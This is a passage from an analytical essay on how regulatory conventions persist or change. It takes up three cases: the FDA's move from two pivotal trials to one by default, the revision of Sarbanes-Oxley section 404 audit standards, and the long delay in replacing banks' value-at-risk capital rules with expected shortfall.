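The AIDS epidemic created pressure to relax the two-trial convention. In 1987 the FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, based on a single trial of 282 patients. The trial stopped early after 19 patients on placebo and one on AZT had died, and repeating it would have been unethical.

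Patients' groups wanted the agency to go further, and in 1992 it created accelerated approval by regulation. A company can get this approval by showing an effect on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size or immune cell count that is likely to predict a real benefit, but it must confirm the benefit in a later trial. BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* notes that this often allows a drug onto the market after one pivotal trial, especially in cancer. A health emergency therefore loosened a requirement that an earlier disaster had helped to create.

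In 1997 Congress amended the definition of substantial evidence to let the FDA accept, at its discretion, one adequate and well-controlled trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease or data on how the drug acts in the body. In 1998 the FDA said this clarified that it could make exceptions to the "general requirement" of more than one trial. The statute had never specified two trials, and the amendment made clear that its plural wording, "investigations", did not always require more than one.

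After that, the share of drugs with two trials fell steadily. Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that for drugs approved between 2005 and 2012, 37 percent of approved uses rested on a single pivotal trial. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Narayan, Irvin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which the share of approvals with two pivotal trials fell from about 81 percent in the mid-1990s to about 53 percent in 2015–2017. In the paper's own count, which starts in 2016, the share of new drugs with three or more supporting trials fell from 59 percent that year to 6 percent in 2024, when 69 percent had just one.

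These two sets of figures conflict, because if only about half of new drugs had two pivotal trials around 2016, 59 percent cannot have had three. Narayan and colleagues also counted closely related studies that the FDA mentioned in its reasoning, which probably raised their early figures and made the fall look steeper than it was. The level at the end of the period is more believable, since Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, likewise says that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial plus supporting evidence.

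The two-trial convention weakened, but controlled trials have been a legal requirement for over sixty years, and nobody has found a better general way to learn whether a drug works. The number of trials was a matter of interpretation, set out mainly in guidance, so officials could depart from it drug by drug. The convention was path dependent because companies, reviewers and foreign regulators had organised their work around two trials, and it took twenty years or more to fade after Congress expressly allowed one. The lock-in was weak, because reviewers could and did accept one trial where they thought it was enough.

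### One trial as the default

In late 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, told an interviewer that the agency would soon ask for one trial by default. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported his estimate that it could update its guidance within three to six months. In February 2026 Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Makary published the full statement, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They wrote that the agency would now base approval of new products on one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence.

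They accept that the chance of a false success is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two, but argue that this calculation applies to inert substances, whereas companies now test drugs whose mechanism they understand and whose effects they can follow in the blood or in tumours. They add that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one, and that a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million. Drugs with a vague mechanism or a short-term outcome, they allow, may still need two trials. They answer the objection that the agency was already flexible by saying that defaults influence institutions, so changing this one should matter.

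Their point about design is right. The argument from biology is weaker, because well-understood drugs often fail in late trials. In 2017 the FDA published 22 cases in which promising mid-stage results did not hold up in the final trials. The heart drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed irregular heartbeats, and doctors expected them to save lives. When researchers ran a large controlled trial, 63 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 on placebo.

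Biogen ran two trials of its Alzheimer's drug aducanumab with the same design, and one suggested that the drug slowed mental decline while the other found no benefit. If the company had run only the favorable trial, the drug would have looked like a success. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2021 because it cleared plaques from the brain, and Biogen dropped it in 2024. *From Signal to Certainty* makes a similar case for a second trial in chronic lung disease, where treatment effects are modest, patients vary widely and good biological markers are scarce.

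Much of the early criticism was about procedure. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, who asked whether anyone had been consulted. Califf thought the argument reasonable but said that a journal article was too short to set out a policy. Richard Pazdur, who had long led the agency's cancer work, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and how it became public were among his reasons for leaving.

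By July, Makary had resigned and the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was disowning some of his announcements. DeGette (2026), in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, complained that FDA rules forbid making policy through journal articles. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, reports that Diamantas assured DeGette that two other articles by Makary and Prasad, on cell therapies and on treatments for very rare diseases, were not policy. The one-trial article was not in dispute.

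By then it also had firmer support, because in June the agency had issued a revised draft of its guidance, FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). The 2019 draft had listed two trials as the first way to meet the standard, while the new one lists a single trial plus confirmatory evidence first and "more than one" after it. The new draft is stricter in one respect. Under it, one large trial across many hospitals can no longer count as two, so a single trial always needs confirmatory evidence.

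A weaker trial needs stronger supporting evidence. King & Spalding's *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026) explains that a company can support an ordinary trial with strong evidence, generally from controlled trials in related diseases or of related drugs. If it has none, early-phase data may be enough, but then the main trial must be "highly persuasive", with clear results on outcomes that matter to patients and consistent findings across subgroups. The law firm's list of conditions includes no numerical cutoff, which leaves open whether a lone trial has to meet something like the 1-in-1,600 standard or only the usual 1 in 40.

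Comments closed on 22 September, and the guidance was still a draft in early December. Diamantas has since resigned too, and Bascom and Cooper report that Sara Brenner will be the next acting commissioner, so people who did not propose the policy will decide on a final version. A guidance document is easy to revise in either direction, which makes it hard for a company to plan a trial that will take years.

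Companies may still run a second trial to satisfy European regulators. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single-study applications since 2001, but it wants statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In September the agency's leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position". A company that hopes to sell its drug in both Europe and the United States has to plan for the stricter regulator.

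## Audits of internal controls after Enron and WorldCom

American rules on company accounts changed much faster than the expensive convention in drug regulation, which took decades to loosen. In 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, Congress ordered auditors to examine companies' internal controls and left the method to a new audit board. The board's first method proved very expensive, and the board replaced it in a little over three years without a change to the statute.

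### From Enron's bankruptcy to the Sarbanes–Oxley Act

Enron, which had hidden debts in off-the-books partnerships, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. The House Financial Services Committee held its first hearing on the collapse that month. On 24 April 2002, after a single day of debate, the House voted 334 to 90 to pass a bill sponsored by the committee's chairman, Michael Oxley.

The Senate moved more slowly. According to Romano's *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the Banking Committee, needed the support of Michael Enzi, the only certified public accountant in the Senate. Enzi wanted accountants to have seats on the new board that would regulate their profession, and Sarbanes agreed to two. The committee approved the bill on 18 June.

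A week later WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which inflated its profits. Share prices were falling steeply, and congressional elections were due in November. The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill by 97 votes to none on 15 July, and WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July. On 25 July both chambers passed a combined bill with three votes against. President Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on 30 July, less than eight months after Enron's bankruptcy.

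### What section 404 requires

Internal controls over financial reporting are the procedures a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts. For example, when someone moves a cost from expenses to investments, a company may require a second employee to check the documents and approve the entry. WorldCom's fraud consisted of such entries, which its accountants made without supporting documents because senior executives told them to. A powerful person can therefore override a control that exists on paper.

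Section 404(a) of the Act requires management to assess each year whether the company's controls work, and to publish the result. In the example, staff would pick a sample of the year's entries and check that each had a second approval and a valid reason. Section 404(b) requires the outside auditor of the company's accounts to attest to management's assessment, or give a formal independent opinion on it. The auditor would also test entries, and might ask whether the second employee was in a position to refuse. If management or the auditor finds a material weakness, a flaw that could plausibly let a significant error into the published accounts, management cannot call the controls effective.

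Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reused a rule from an earlier crisis. In 1977, after a scandal over foreign bribes, Congress ordered public companies to keep adequate internal controls. In 1991, after hundreds of savings banks had failed, it required larger banks to assess their controls and have an auditor attest to the assessment. Section 404 extended the banks' rule to nearly all public companies.

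### Auditing Standard No. 2 and its cost

Section 404 is two short paragraphs long and does not say how to test a control. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, to write the rules for management. It left the rules for auditors to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit body that the Act created and the SEC supervises. In March 2004 the PCAOB adopted Auditing Standard No. 2.

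The standard was largely prescriptive. Every year, auditors had to follow at least one transaction of each major type through the company's books from start to finish. They had to judge management's assessment process as well as the controls. Their main evidence had to come from their own work, even if internal auditors had already tested the same controls. They could make little use of what they had learned the year before. Audit firms also had reason to read the standard strictly, because Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had just collapsed and the PCAOB was about to start inspecting the remaining firms.

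In 2003 the SEC estimated that section 404 would cost companies an average of about $91,000 a year. In early 2005, 217 companies told Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, that their first year had cost an average of $4.36 million. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the SEC left out the auditor's fee and averaged over thousands of companies, many of them tiny, while the surveyed companies had average revenue of $5 billion. But even without about $1.3 million in auditors' fees, the survey average was more than thirty times the SEC's estimate. A later, broader SEC survey found an average of $2.87 million for companies that needed an attestation, so the estimate was far too low even after allowing for size.

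Small companies complained most. According to Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*, the Government Accountability Office found that companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees per $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents at companies worth over $1 billion. Because the SEC had postponed section 404 for most companies in the smaller group, the gap shows that audits in general weigh more heavily on small companies, and is a poor measure of what section 404 cost them.

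### Auditing Standard No. 5

Regulators first tried guidance, telling auditors in 2005 to use more judgement, but costs stayed high. In December 2006 the PCAOB proposed a new standard. The board received 175 comments, most of which supported the general approach, according to its *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*. It adopted Auditing Standard No. 5 in May 2007. The SEC (2007) approved the standard unanimously in July and said it should reduce unnecessary costs, especially for smaller companies. Congress did not have to vote, and the text of section 404 did not change.

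| Part of the auditor's work | Standard No. 2 (2004) | Standard No. 5 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to test | Detailed coverage of every significant account | Start with company-wide controls, then concentrate on the riskiest accounts |
| Earlier audits | Each year's audit largely stands alone | Past results can reduce testing of low-risk controls |
| Tests by the company's own staff | The auditor's own work must supply the main evidence | The auditor can rely on them more, especially where risk is low |
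| Opinions | One on management's assessment and one on the controls | One on the controls |

Hamilton (2007) notes that the new standard stressed controls against management fraud and the process of closing the books at the end of a period. An auditor could therefore spend more time on the kind of entry that WorldCom's executives ordered, and less on routine payments. The last row of the table shows how much room the regulators had to interpret the statute. The statute requires the auditor to attest to management's assessment, but the SEC accepted an opinion on the controls themselves as meeting that requirement.

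The SEC's survey found that the average total cost of complying with section 404 afterwards fell from $2.87 million to $2.33 million, or 19 percent, for companies with an auditor's attestation. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) reports that a 2011 study by its staff also found a statistically significant fall in costs, including audit fees, after the new standard. Part of this fall would probably have happened anyway, because companies had already paid to set up their systems and auditors had gained experience.

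Auditors also found ineffective controls at fewer companies, about one in six in the first year and fewer than one in twenty by 2010. Much of that decline came before 2007, as companies repaired their controls, so it doesn't show that the new standard made auditors miss more. The PCAOB's inspections are better evidence of a problem. Inspectors reviewed 309 combined audits of accounts and controls in 2010 and found that in 15 percent of them the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the controls. The next year the figure was 22 percent.

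Since then, inspectors' demands may have raised costs again. In GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a director on one company's audit committee said that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million, which the director blamed on the PCAOB. PCAOB officials replied that neither the standard nor their approach to inspections had changed since 2007. GAO found no significant change in audit fees from 2019 to 2023 in its own sample of 98 companies. If the director is right, inspectors can make a flexible standard strict in practice.

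### Romano's critique

Romano called four of the Act's requirements "quack corporate governance", and the phrase became its critics' slogan. The Act required audit committees to consist entirely of independent directors, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audited, banned companies from lending money to their executives, and required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify the accounts personally.

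Romano argued that these were old proposals whose supporters used Enron to get them passed. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, tried to restrict consulting by auditors in 2000, but accountants and their allies in Congress strongly opposed him. After Enron, the profession was too weak politically to stop him.

She also argued that Congress had ignored the research. Most studies found that consulting did not make audits worse, and *Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano 2005), a shorter version of the article, reports that no study had linked independent audit committees to better company performance. Of 63 witnesses at 17 hearings, only five mentioned any data on consulting and audit quality. In the main Senate debate, 23 senators spoke about tougher criminal penalties, eight about audit committees and six about loans to executives.

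The auditor's attestation is not one of Romano's four targets. In 2005 she discussed section 404 mainly for its cost, and suggested making executive certification optional. Her later *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* generalizes the argument into the "iron law" and adds the certification of internal controls to the list of "off-the-rack" ideas with little research behind them. The 1991 banking law supports her account of where the idea came from. But her case against section 404(b) rests mostly on cost, and the PCAOB reduced that cost without any repeal.

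Other scholars thought she had gone too far. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, accepted that Congress had drafted the Act unevenly, but thought it had improved corporate governance and that there was not yet definitive data on whether the costs of some provisions exceeded their benefits. Spence and Prentice (2007), in *Sarbanes-Oxley as Quack Corporate Governance*, disputed her reading of the research. According to Blackman (2011), in *Regulating After Crises*, the law professor John Coates looked at the same economic evidence and found the costs and benefits harder to weigh than she had.

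### Evidence on the benefits of section 404

Good controls are valuable. Studies reviewed by the SEC link weak ones to more restatements (corrections of published accounts), more fraud later on, and a higher cost of capital, the return that investors demand for their money. In 2009 Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that when auditors confirmed a change in how well a company's controls worked, its cost of raising money from shareholders later changed by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. In 2007, however, Maria Ogneva and colleagues found that the difference in this cost between companies with and without weaknesses disappeared once they allowed for other characteristics.

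It is harder to show that the auditor's attestation improves controls. The strongest evidence in its favour is the SEC's 2011 staff study, which found that auditors' tests generally led companies to disclose weaknesses that management had not reported. But auditors also miss many weaknesses. GAO describes a 2023 study of companies that had to restate their accounts. Auditors had warned of bad controls beforehand at 34 percent of them, and had given the other 66 percent a favourable opinion that they revised only after the problem became public.

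Comparing restatements at exempt and non-exempt companies does not settle whether attestation reduces mistakes. Exempt companies made 62 percent of all restatements in 2023, though they are about half of all companies. But exempt companies are smaller and often younger, and such companies make more mistakes with or without an attestation. Excluding newly listed companies, 2.5 percent of exempt companies made a material restatement each year between 2014 and 2016, compared with 2.7 percent of mid-sized companies that needed an attestation.

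In 2010 Peter Iliev made a cleaner comparison, between companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. Those above the threshold reported earnings more cautiously, but their audit fees roughly doubled, and he concluded that compliance reduced the market value of small companies. His data come from the years when Standard No. 2 was in force, so they are weak evidence about the cheaper audits that followed.

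Critics of Section 404(b) argue that the required check costs more than it is worth, especially for smaller companies. They have not identified a better method that the law prevents auditors from using to check controls, so the section does not meet the test for lock-in.

### Exemptions for small and new companies

The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 made no exception for small companies. Oxley later said that, in hindsight, he would have given small and medium-sized companies more flexibility. Between 2003 and 2009 the SEC repeatedly postponed compliance with section 404 for companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) of less than $75 million. Congress permanently exempted these companies from the auditor's attestation in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis.

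Romano cites the eight years this took as proof that Congress is slow to correct its mistakes. Congress was slow to change the statute, but because of the postponements, most of the small companies did not have to pay for an attestation in the meantime.

The Dodd–Frank Act also asked the SEC to study relief for companies with a float between $75 million and $250 million. SEC staff found no specific evidence that the savings would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal (2011). Congress nevertheless created a different exemption in the 2012 Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which excuses newly listed companies from the attestation for up to five years, unless they grow too large first. The revenue limit is now $1.235 billion.

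The SEC itself widened the exemption in 2020 to include companies with a float under $700 million and revenue under $100 million. It could do so because the 2010 law exempts companies according to categories that the SEC defines. A study of the change found that far fewer of the affected companies obtained an attestation, but that neither the weaknesses they disclosed nor the quality of their accounts differed significantly from those of companies still required to obtain one. Fewer than 6 percent of exempt companies pay for an attestation voluntarily, which suggests that most managers think it costs more than it is worth to them, although the SEC points out that they may ignore benefits to the wider market.

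Pressure for more exemptions grew in 2025. At a House hearing in June, Representative Ann Wagner said that the attestation could cost a small company more than $1 million a year (Ho 2025, *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*). GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 percent, in the year a company lost its exemption, not counting the company's internal costs.

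In May 2026 the SEC proposed requiring auditor attestation of internal controls only from companies with a float of at least $2 billion for two consecutive years and at least five years of public reporting. About 1,600 more companies would be exempt, some 60 percent of those now covered. The remaining companies account for 93.5 percent of the market's total float. The SEC argues, among other things, that its $700 million threshold for the largest companies, which dates from 2005, is out of date. It covered about 18 percent of companies then and covers 35 percent now. But the main threshold for the attestation today is $75 million, and $2 billion is more than 25 times as high, a far larger increase than rising share prices would justify.

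The SEC also hopes that lower costs will persuade more companies to list on the stock market. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who wrote to the SEC about the plan, calls the evidence for this mixed at best. He points out that the five-year rule would exempt GE Vernova, a power-equipment maker with a float of $144 billion, because it separated from General Electric only in 2024. Its auditor already attests to its controls. *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (Ho, 2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also opposes the plan.

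Georgiev also doubts that the SEC has the authority to carry out its plan. Congress tied the exemption to the SEC's definitions in 2010 to excuse the smallest companies, and he questions whether the same wording lets the agency excuse most of the companies the rule now covers. The SEC had not adopted the plan by the end of October.

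## Value-at-risk and the 2009 patch to bank capital rules

Bank regulators have been much slower than the audit board to replace an early method. They adopted a stopgap in July 2009, during the financial crisis, and in December 2026 banks in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom still use it to calculate the capital for their trading.

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that it does not have to pay back, mainly money from shareholders and retained profits. Capital absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything, so regulators require a minimum amount, and more for riskier assets.

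### How banks' own models entered the rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, sets international minimum standards for bank capital, which have no legal force until each country writes them into its own rules. The first standard, from 1988, dealt mainly with the risk that borrowers would not repay. It largely ignored losses from falling market prices, which matter most in a bank's trading book, the securities and derivatives it holds to sell.

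In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard formula for trading losses. Banks asked to use their own models instead, and in January 1996 the Committee let them. Work on the rule began well before trading losses destroyed the British bank Barings in 1995, so it was not a response to a crisis. But large banks had started using such models only a few years earlier.

The models produce a number called value-at-risk, or VaR. A ten-day 99 percent VaR of $50 million means the bank should lose no more than $50 million in 99 out of 100 ten-day periods. The most common way to calculate it is historical simulation. The bank takes the positions it holds today, works out what they would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days, and ranks the results. The one-day VaR is close to the fifth-worst result, because 1 percent of 500 days is five. Banks can multiply this by the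 square root of ten to get a ten-day figure.

Under the 1996 rules, a bank had to hold capital equal to three times its average VaR over the previous sixty business days, or the previous day's VaR if that was higher. Supervisors also counted the days on which the bank's loss exceeded its one-day VaR. A bank with too many of these exceptions had to use a multiplier of up to four instead of three.

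The Basel Committee knew that value-at-risk had weaknesses. Its *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996) warned that extreme price movements are more common than the usual statistical assumptions imply, that the past may be a poor guide to the future, and that models cannot capture exceptional events. The multiplier of 3 was meant to compensate for these weaknesses. Many banks thought it too high, but the Committee kept it and reserved the right to change the specifications as it gained experience.

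### What VaR leaves out

A multiplier cannot correct for the unlikely losses that VaR leaves out. Suppose a bond has a 0.8 percent chance of losing 100 over the next ten days and otherwise loses nothing. Because the chance of a loss is below 1 percent, the bond's 99 percent VaR is 0, and so is three times that figure. Both would still be 0 if the possible loss were 1,000.

If a trader holds two such bonds from unrelated companies, the probability that neither loses is 0.992 × 0.992, or about 98.4 percent. The probability of losing at least 100 is therefore about 1.6 percent, which is more than 1 percent, so the VaR of the pair is 100. Two units of the same bond would have a VaR of 0, although they could lose 200 at once. A trader can therefore get a lower VaR by putting everything into one bond, even though regulators want traders to diversify.

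Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, which regulators define as the worst 2.5 percent. For one bond, these are the 0.8 percent of cases in which it loses 100 and 1.7 percent in which it loses nothing, so the average is 0.8 × 100 ÷ 2.5 = 32. For two different bonds it is 64.

| Holding | 99% VaR | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 32 |
| Two different bonds | 100 | 64 |
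| Two units of one bond | 0 | 64 |
| Ten different bonds | 100 | about 111 |
| Ten units of one bond | 0 | 320 |

Under expected shortfall, the trader no longer faces a penalty for spreading the risk across two bonds, but gets no reward for it either. Spreading it across ten brings a large reward.

Philippe Artzner and colleagues published this objection to VaR in 1999, in a paper on the properties a sensible risk measure should have, including that combining two portfolios should never create extra risk. The choice of 2.5 percent makes the change of metric smaller than it looks. If losses follow a bell curve, 97.5 percent expected shortfall and 99 percent VaR are almost equal, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations. The gap widens when extreme losses are more common than the curve implies.

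### The models in 2007 and 2008

According to the finance scholar Philippe Jorion, a good model should produce two or three exceptions a year at the 99 percent level. In the third quarter of 2007 alone, when the market for American mortgage securities seized up, the Swiss bank UBS had 16, its first since 1998, and Credit Suisse had seven. *Risk* magazine's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* also lists ten at Bear Stearns and five at Goldman Sachs. These two banks reported VaR at the 95 percent level, where about three exceptions a quarter are normal, so Goldman's five were unremarkable.

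UBS reported 29 value-at-risk exceptions in 2007 and 50 in 2008. The 2008 figure understates the problem, because the bank had moved its riskiest mortgage positions out of the calculation at the start of that year. UBS blamed extreme price movements and hedges that failed when positions meant to offset each other stopped moving together. It also acknowledged that its model was slow to react because it used five years of data, most of it from calm periods.

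UBS's ten-day VaR averaged 509 million Swiss francs in 2007, so even at the highest multiplier the rule would have required only about 2 billion francs of capital. Jorion puts the bank's losses on mortgage securities that year at $19 billion. The comparison is a little unfair because the losses built up over months and VaR covers only ten days, but the Committee had meant the multiplier to cushion losses over an extended period too.

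*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014), a Federal Reserve study, used confidential daily figures from five large American banks. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR, and the banks' VaR was roughly twice as high as it needed to be. From then on, losses exceeded VaR on 2.7 to 4 percent of days at three of the banks, and on 5 and 10 percent of days at the other two. The banks took months to raise their estimates. Over the whole period, the share of days on which losses exceeded VaR was statistically indistinguishable from 1 percent at four of the five banks. A supervisor who checked only the long-run average would have found nothing wrong at those four, even though nearly all of these losses came in the crisis.

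O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a simple model that gives more weight to recent swings in profit and loss. It produced fewer exceptions in the crisis, and they did not cluster. So the banks were estimating VaR badly, from old data, and VaR is also a poor metric for rare, large losses. The regulators' first response dealt mainly with the estimation problem.

### Basel 2.5

The Committee published the new rules in July 2009, ten months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They became known as Basel 2.5 because they amended the second Basel accord while the Committee was working on a third. The formula in the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009) adds a second term to the old one:

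capital = max(VaR yesterday, m₁ × average VaR) + max(latest stressed VaR, m₂ × average stressed VaR)

Both averages cover sixty business days, and both multipliers, m₁ and m₂, are at least 3. Exceptions can add up to 1 to each.

Stressed VaR is the VaR of today's positions, calculated with prices from a continuous twelve-month period of severe losses. The Committee suggested 2007–2008 as a suitable period for many banks. A bank with an average VaR of $40 million and an average stressed VaR of $100 million would need 3 × 40 = $120 million of capital under the old rules and 120 + 3 × 100 = $420 million under the new ones.

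After this change, a few quiet years could no longer shrink the whole requirement. But stressed VaR uses the same models, 99 percent confidence level and ten-day horizon as ordinary VaR, and has the same flaw. The bond in the example would have a stressed VaR of 100 if its chance of loss in the crisis year was 3 percent, but 0 if the chance was 0.9 percent. Supervisors also had no direct way to check stressed VaR, because they could not compare a forecast for 2008 with this year's trading results. The exceptions that raise both multipliers therefore come from ordinary VaR.

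The Committee reused VaR, a metric that had just failed, because every large trading bank already had the software to calculate it and needed only to feed it different data. Expected shortfall would have required agreement on new parameters, new tests of the models and new supervisory approvals. In 2009 the Committee wanted more capital in banks quickly, and it succeeded. Its impact study, as reported by the trade news site DerivSource, found that the package raised average capital for the trading book to two or three times the earlier level, excluding one specialised type of credit trading.

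Another part of the package extended a requirement that the Committee had agreed in 2005, making banks hold extra capital against the chance that a bond issuer defaults or is downgraded. The Committee was not satisfied that any existing model captured the risk of securitisations, which are securities backed by pools of loans, so it generally took them out of banks' models and set fixed charges. For the highest credit ratings the standard charge was 1.6 percent, or 3.2 percent if the pool itself consisted of securitisations. These charges also relied on a discredited measure, since rating agencies had given top ratings to many of the mortgage securities that collapsed in 2007.

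That choice delayed the rules in the United States. The Committee wanted banks to comply by the end of 2010 and then allowed another year. The European Union met the later deadline, but American regulators could not, because the Dodd–Frank Act, also passed in response to the crisis, had barred them from relying on credit ratings. They had to devise another measure, and their version of the rules took effect in January 2013.

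### The replacement

Even the Basel Committee saw Basel 2.5 as temporary. Its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2016) describes the 2009 changes as an answer to "the most pressing deficiencies" and says that structural flaws remained. To address these flaws, the Committee had begun the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). In May 2012, its *Fundamental review of the trading book* proposed moving from VaR to expected shortfall. The final standard followed in January 2016.

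The new standard changes much more than the metric. Banks calibrate expected shortfall to a period of stress. They assume that exiting a position would take 10 to 120 days, depending on how easily it trades. Supervisors approve models for each trading desk separately, and a desk whose model fails the tests has to use a standard formula set by regulators. A stricter boundary between the trading book and the rest of the bank makes it harder to move an asset to the side where it needs less capital.

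Supervisors will still use VaR for backtesting, because anyone can check a VaR forecast by counting the days when losses exceeded it, and there is no equally simple check on an average of rare losses.

According to the Financial Stability Institute's summary *Revised market risk framework* (2017), countries were due to implement the standard by January 2019. In December 2017 the Basel Committee moved the date to January 2022. In January 2019 it issued a revised version to address problems found while monitoring banks' and supervisors' preparations. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, it postponed the date by another year.

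Canada and Japan applied the new rules in 2024 and Switzerland in 2025. The three largest trading centres did not.

| | First start date | Later start dates | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | January 2019 | January 2022, then January 2023 | Date passed almost four years ago |
| European Union | January 2025 | January 2026, then January 2027 | Due in January 2027, with temporary relief |
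| United Kingdom | January 2025 | July 2025, January 2026, then January 2027 | Due in January 2027, with new rules for banks' own models in January 2028 |
| United States | July 2025 | None | New proposal with no date |

A 2019 European Union law required banks only to report figures under the new method. A 2024 law required them to hold capital under that method from January 2025, but allowed the European Commission, the Union's executive, to postpone the requirement by up to two years. The Commission postponed it twice, in 2024 and 2025. Unable to delay the requirement further, it granted temporary relief from parts of the rules in June 2026.

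In Britain the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the bank supervisor, proposed starting the new rules in January 2025. It delayed the start by six months in September 2023, by another six in September 2024, and by a year in January 2025. In July 2025 it also proposed delaying the new rules for banks' own models until January 2028. In the meantime banks can go on using the old rules.

American agencies did not propose their version until July 2023. It covered all of the largest banks' capital requirements, including those for trading, and would have raised them by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against it. In September 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, outlined a revision with a 9 percent rise for the biggest banks, but the agencies never issued it. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies withdrew the 2023 plan and published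 three new proposals, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026) that the new plan gives no deadline.

The Committee adopted the patch more than seventeen years ago. The patch has applied in the United States for nearly fourteen years, and it will have applied in the European Union for fifteen if the new rules start in January as planned. If countries had followed the 2016 timetable, it would have lasted about seven years.

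### Why it has taken so long

Part of the reason is that banks have already invested in their existing systems. A bank that calculates VaR has working data feeds, software, staff and supervisory approvals that cost little to maintain. To move to the new models, it must collect real transaction prices for thousands of risk factors, make traders' figures match the risk department's, and seek approval again for each desk. Pierson's point about existing equipment and training applies here.

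Postponement makes this worse. Bautzer and Wilkes report that risk teams struggle to get money for the work without a deadline. Unprepared banks then have a good argument for further delay, and those that prepared on time have spent money early for nothing.

Competition between countries has probably mattered more. Trading moves easily across borders, so a regulator that raises capital requirements first may only push the business to foreign banks. When the European Commission and the PRA announced delays in 2025, both cited uncertainty about American plans. Wilkes (2026) reported in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* that the Commission wanted new rules to ensure a level playing field with the United States. As long as the United States, the largest market, has no start date for its rules, other regulators have a reason to wait or to weaken their own.

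The audit board did not have this problem because it needed only one regulator's approval to change its standard. How hard a rule is to change also depends on the type of law that contains it. The European Union wrote the Basel standard into legislation, so the Commission can temporarily suspend parts of it, but a permanent change needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

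The third cause is a disagreement about how far to trust banks' own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee reported that it had asked banks to calculate the capital for the same imaginary portfolio. Their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million, partly because national supervisors had set different multipliers. Regulators had also recently seen problems with a model at JPMorgan Chase. In January 2012 the bank introduced a new VaR model for a portfolio of credit derivatives, which halved the portfolio's reported VaR. The portfolio lost about $6 billion that year, and the bank later found errors in the model's spreadsheets.

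The new standard therefore includes two strict tests. The first allows a desk to use its model only if the profits and losses the model explains stay close to those the traders record. The second requires a separate capital charge for any risk factor without enough real transactions behind it. Most of the technical argument since 2016 has been about these two tests rather than expected shortfall.

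The patch comes closer to lock-in than anything in the rules on drugs or audits. A better metric, expected shortfall, has been in print since 1999, and the Committee adopted it in 2016. Banks in countries that have switched to it can already use it to set their required capital, with their supervisors' approval, but a bank in Frankfurt or New York can use it only for its own purposes. VaR models again reacted slowly in March 2020, when markets fell sharply and banks recorded many exceptions. These would have raised multipliers during the slump, so supervisors in the euro area and Britain gave banks relief.

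Two considerations soften this judgement. First, expected shortfall, the better metric, is harder to estimate. When O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for their five banks, it lacked precision and understated the average size of extreme losses in the crisis, when it should have been most useful. Second, Basel 2.5 raised capital requirements from their low 2007 levels, so although the old metric is still in use, the delay has probably reduced safety less than its length suggests.

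### The banks' case against the new rules

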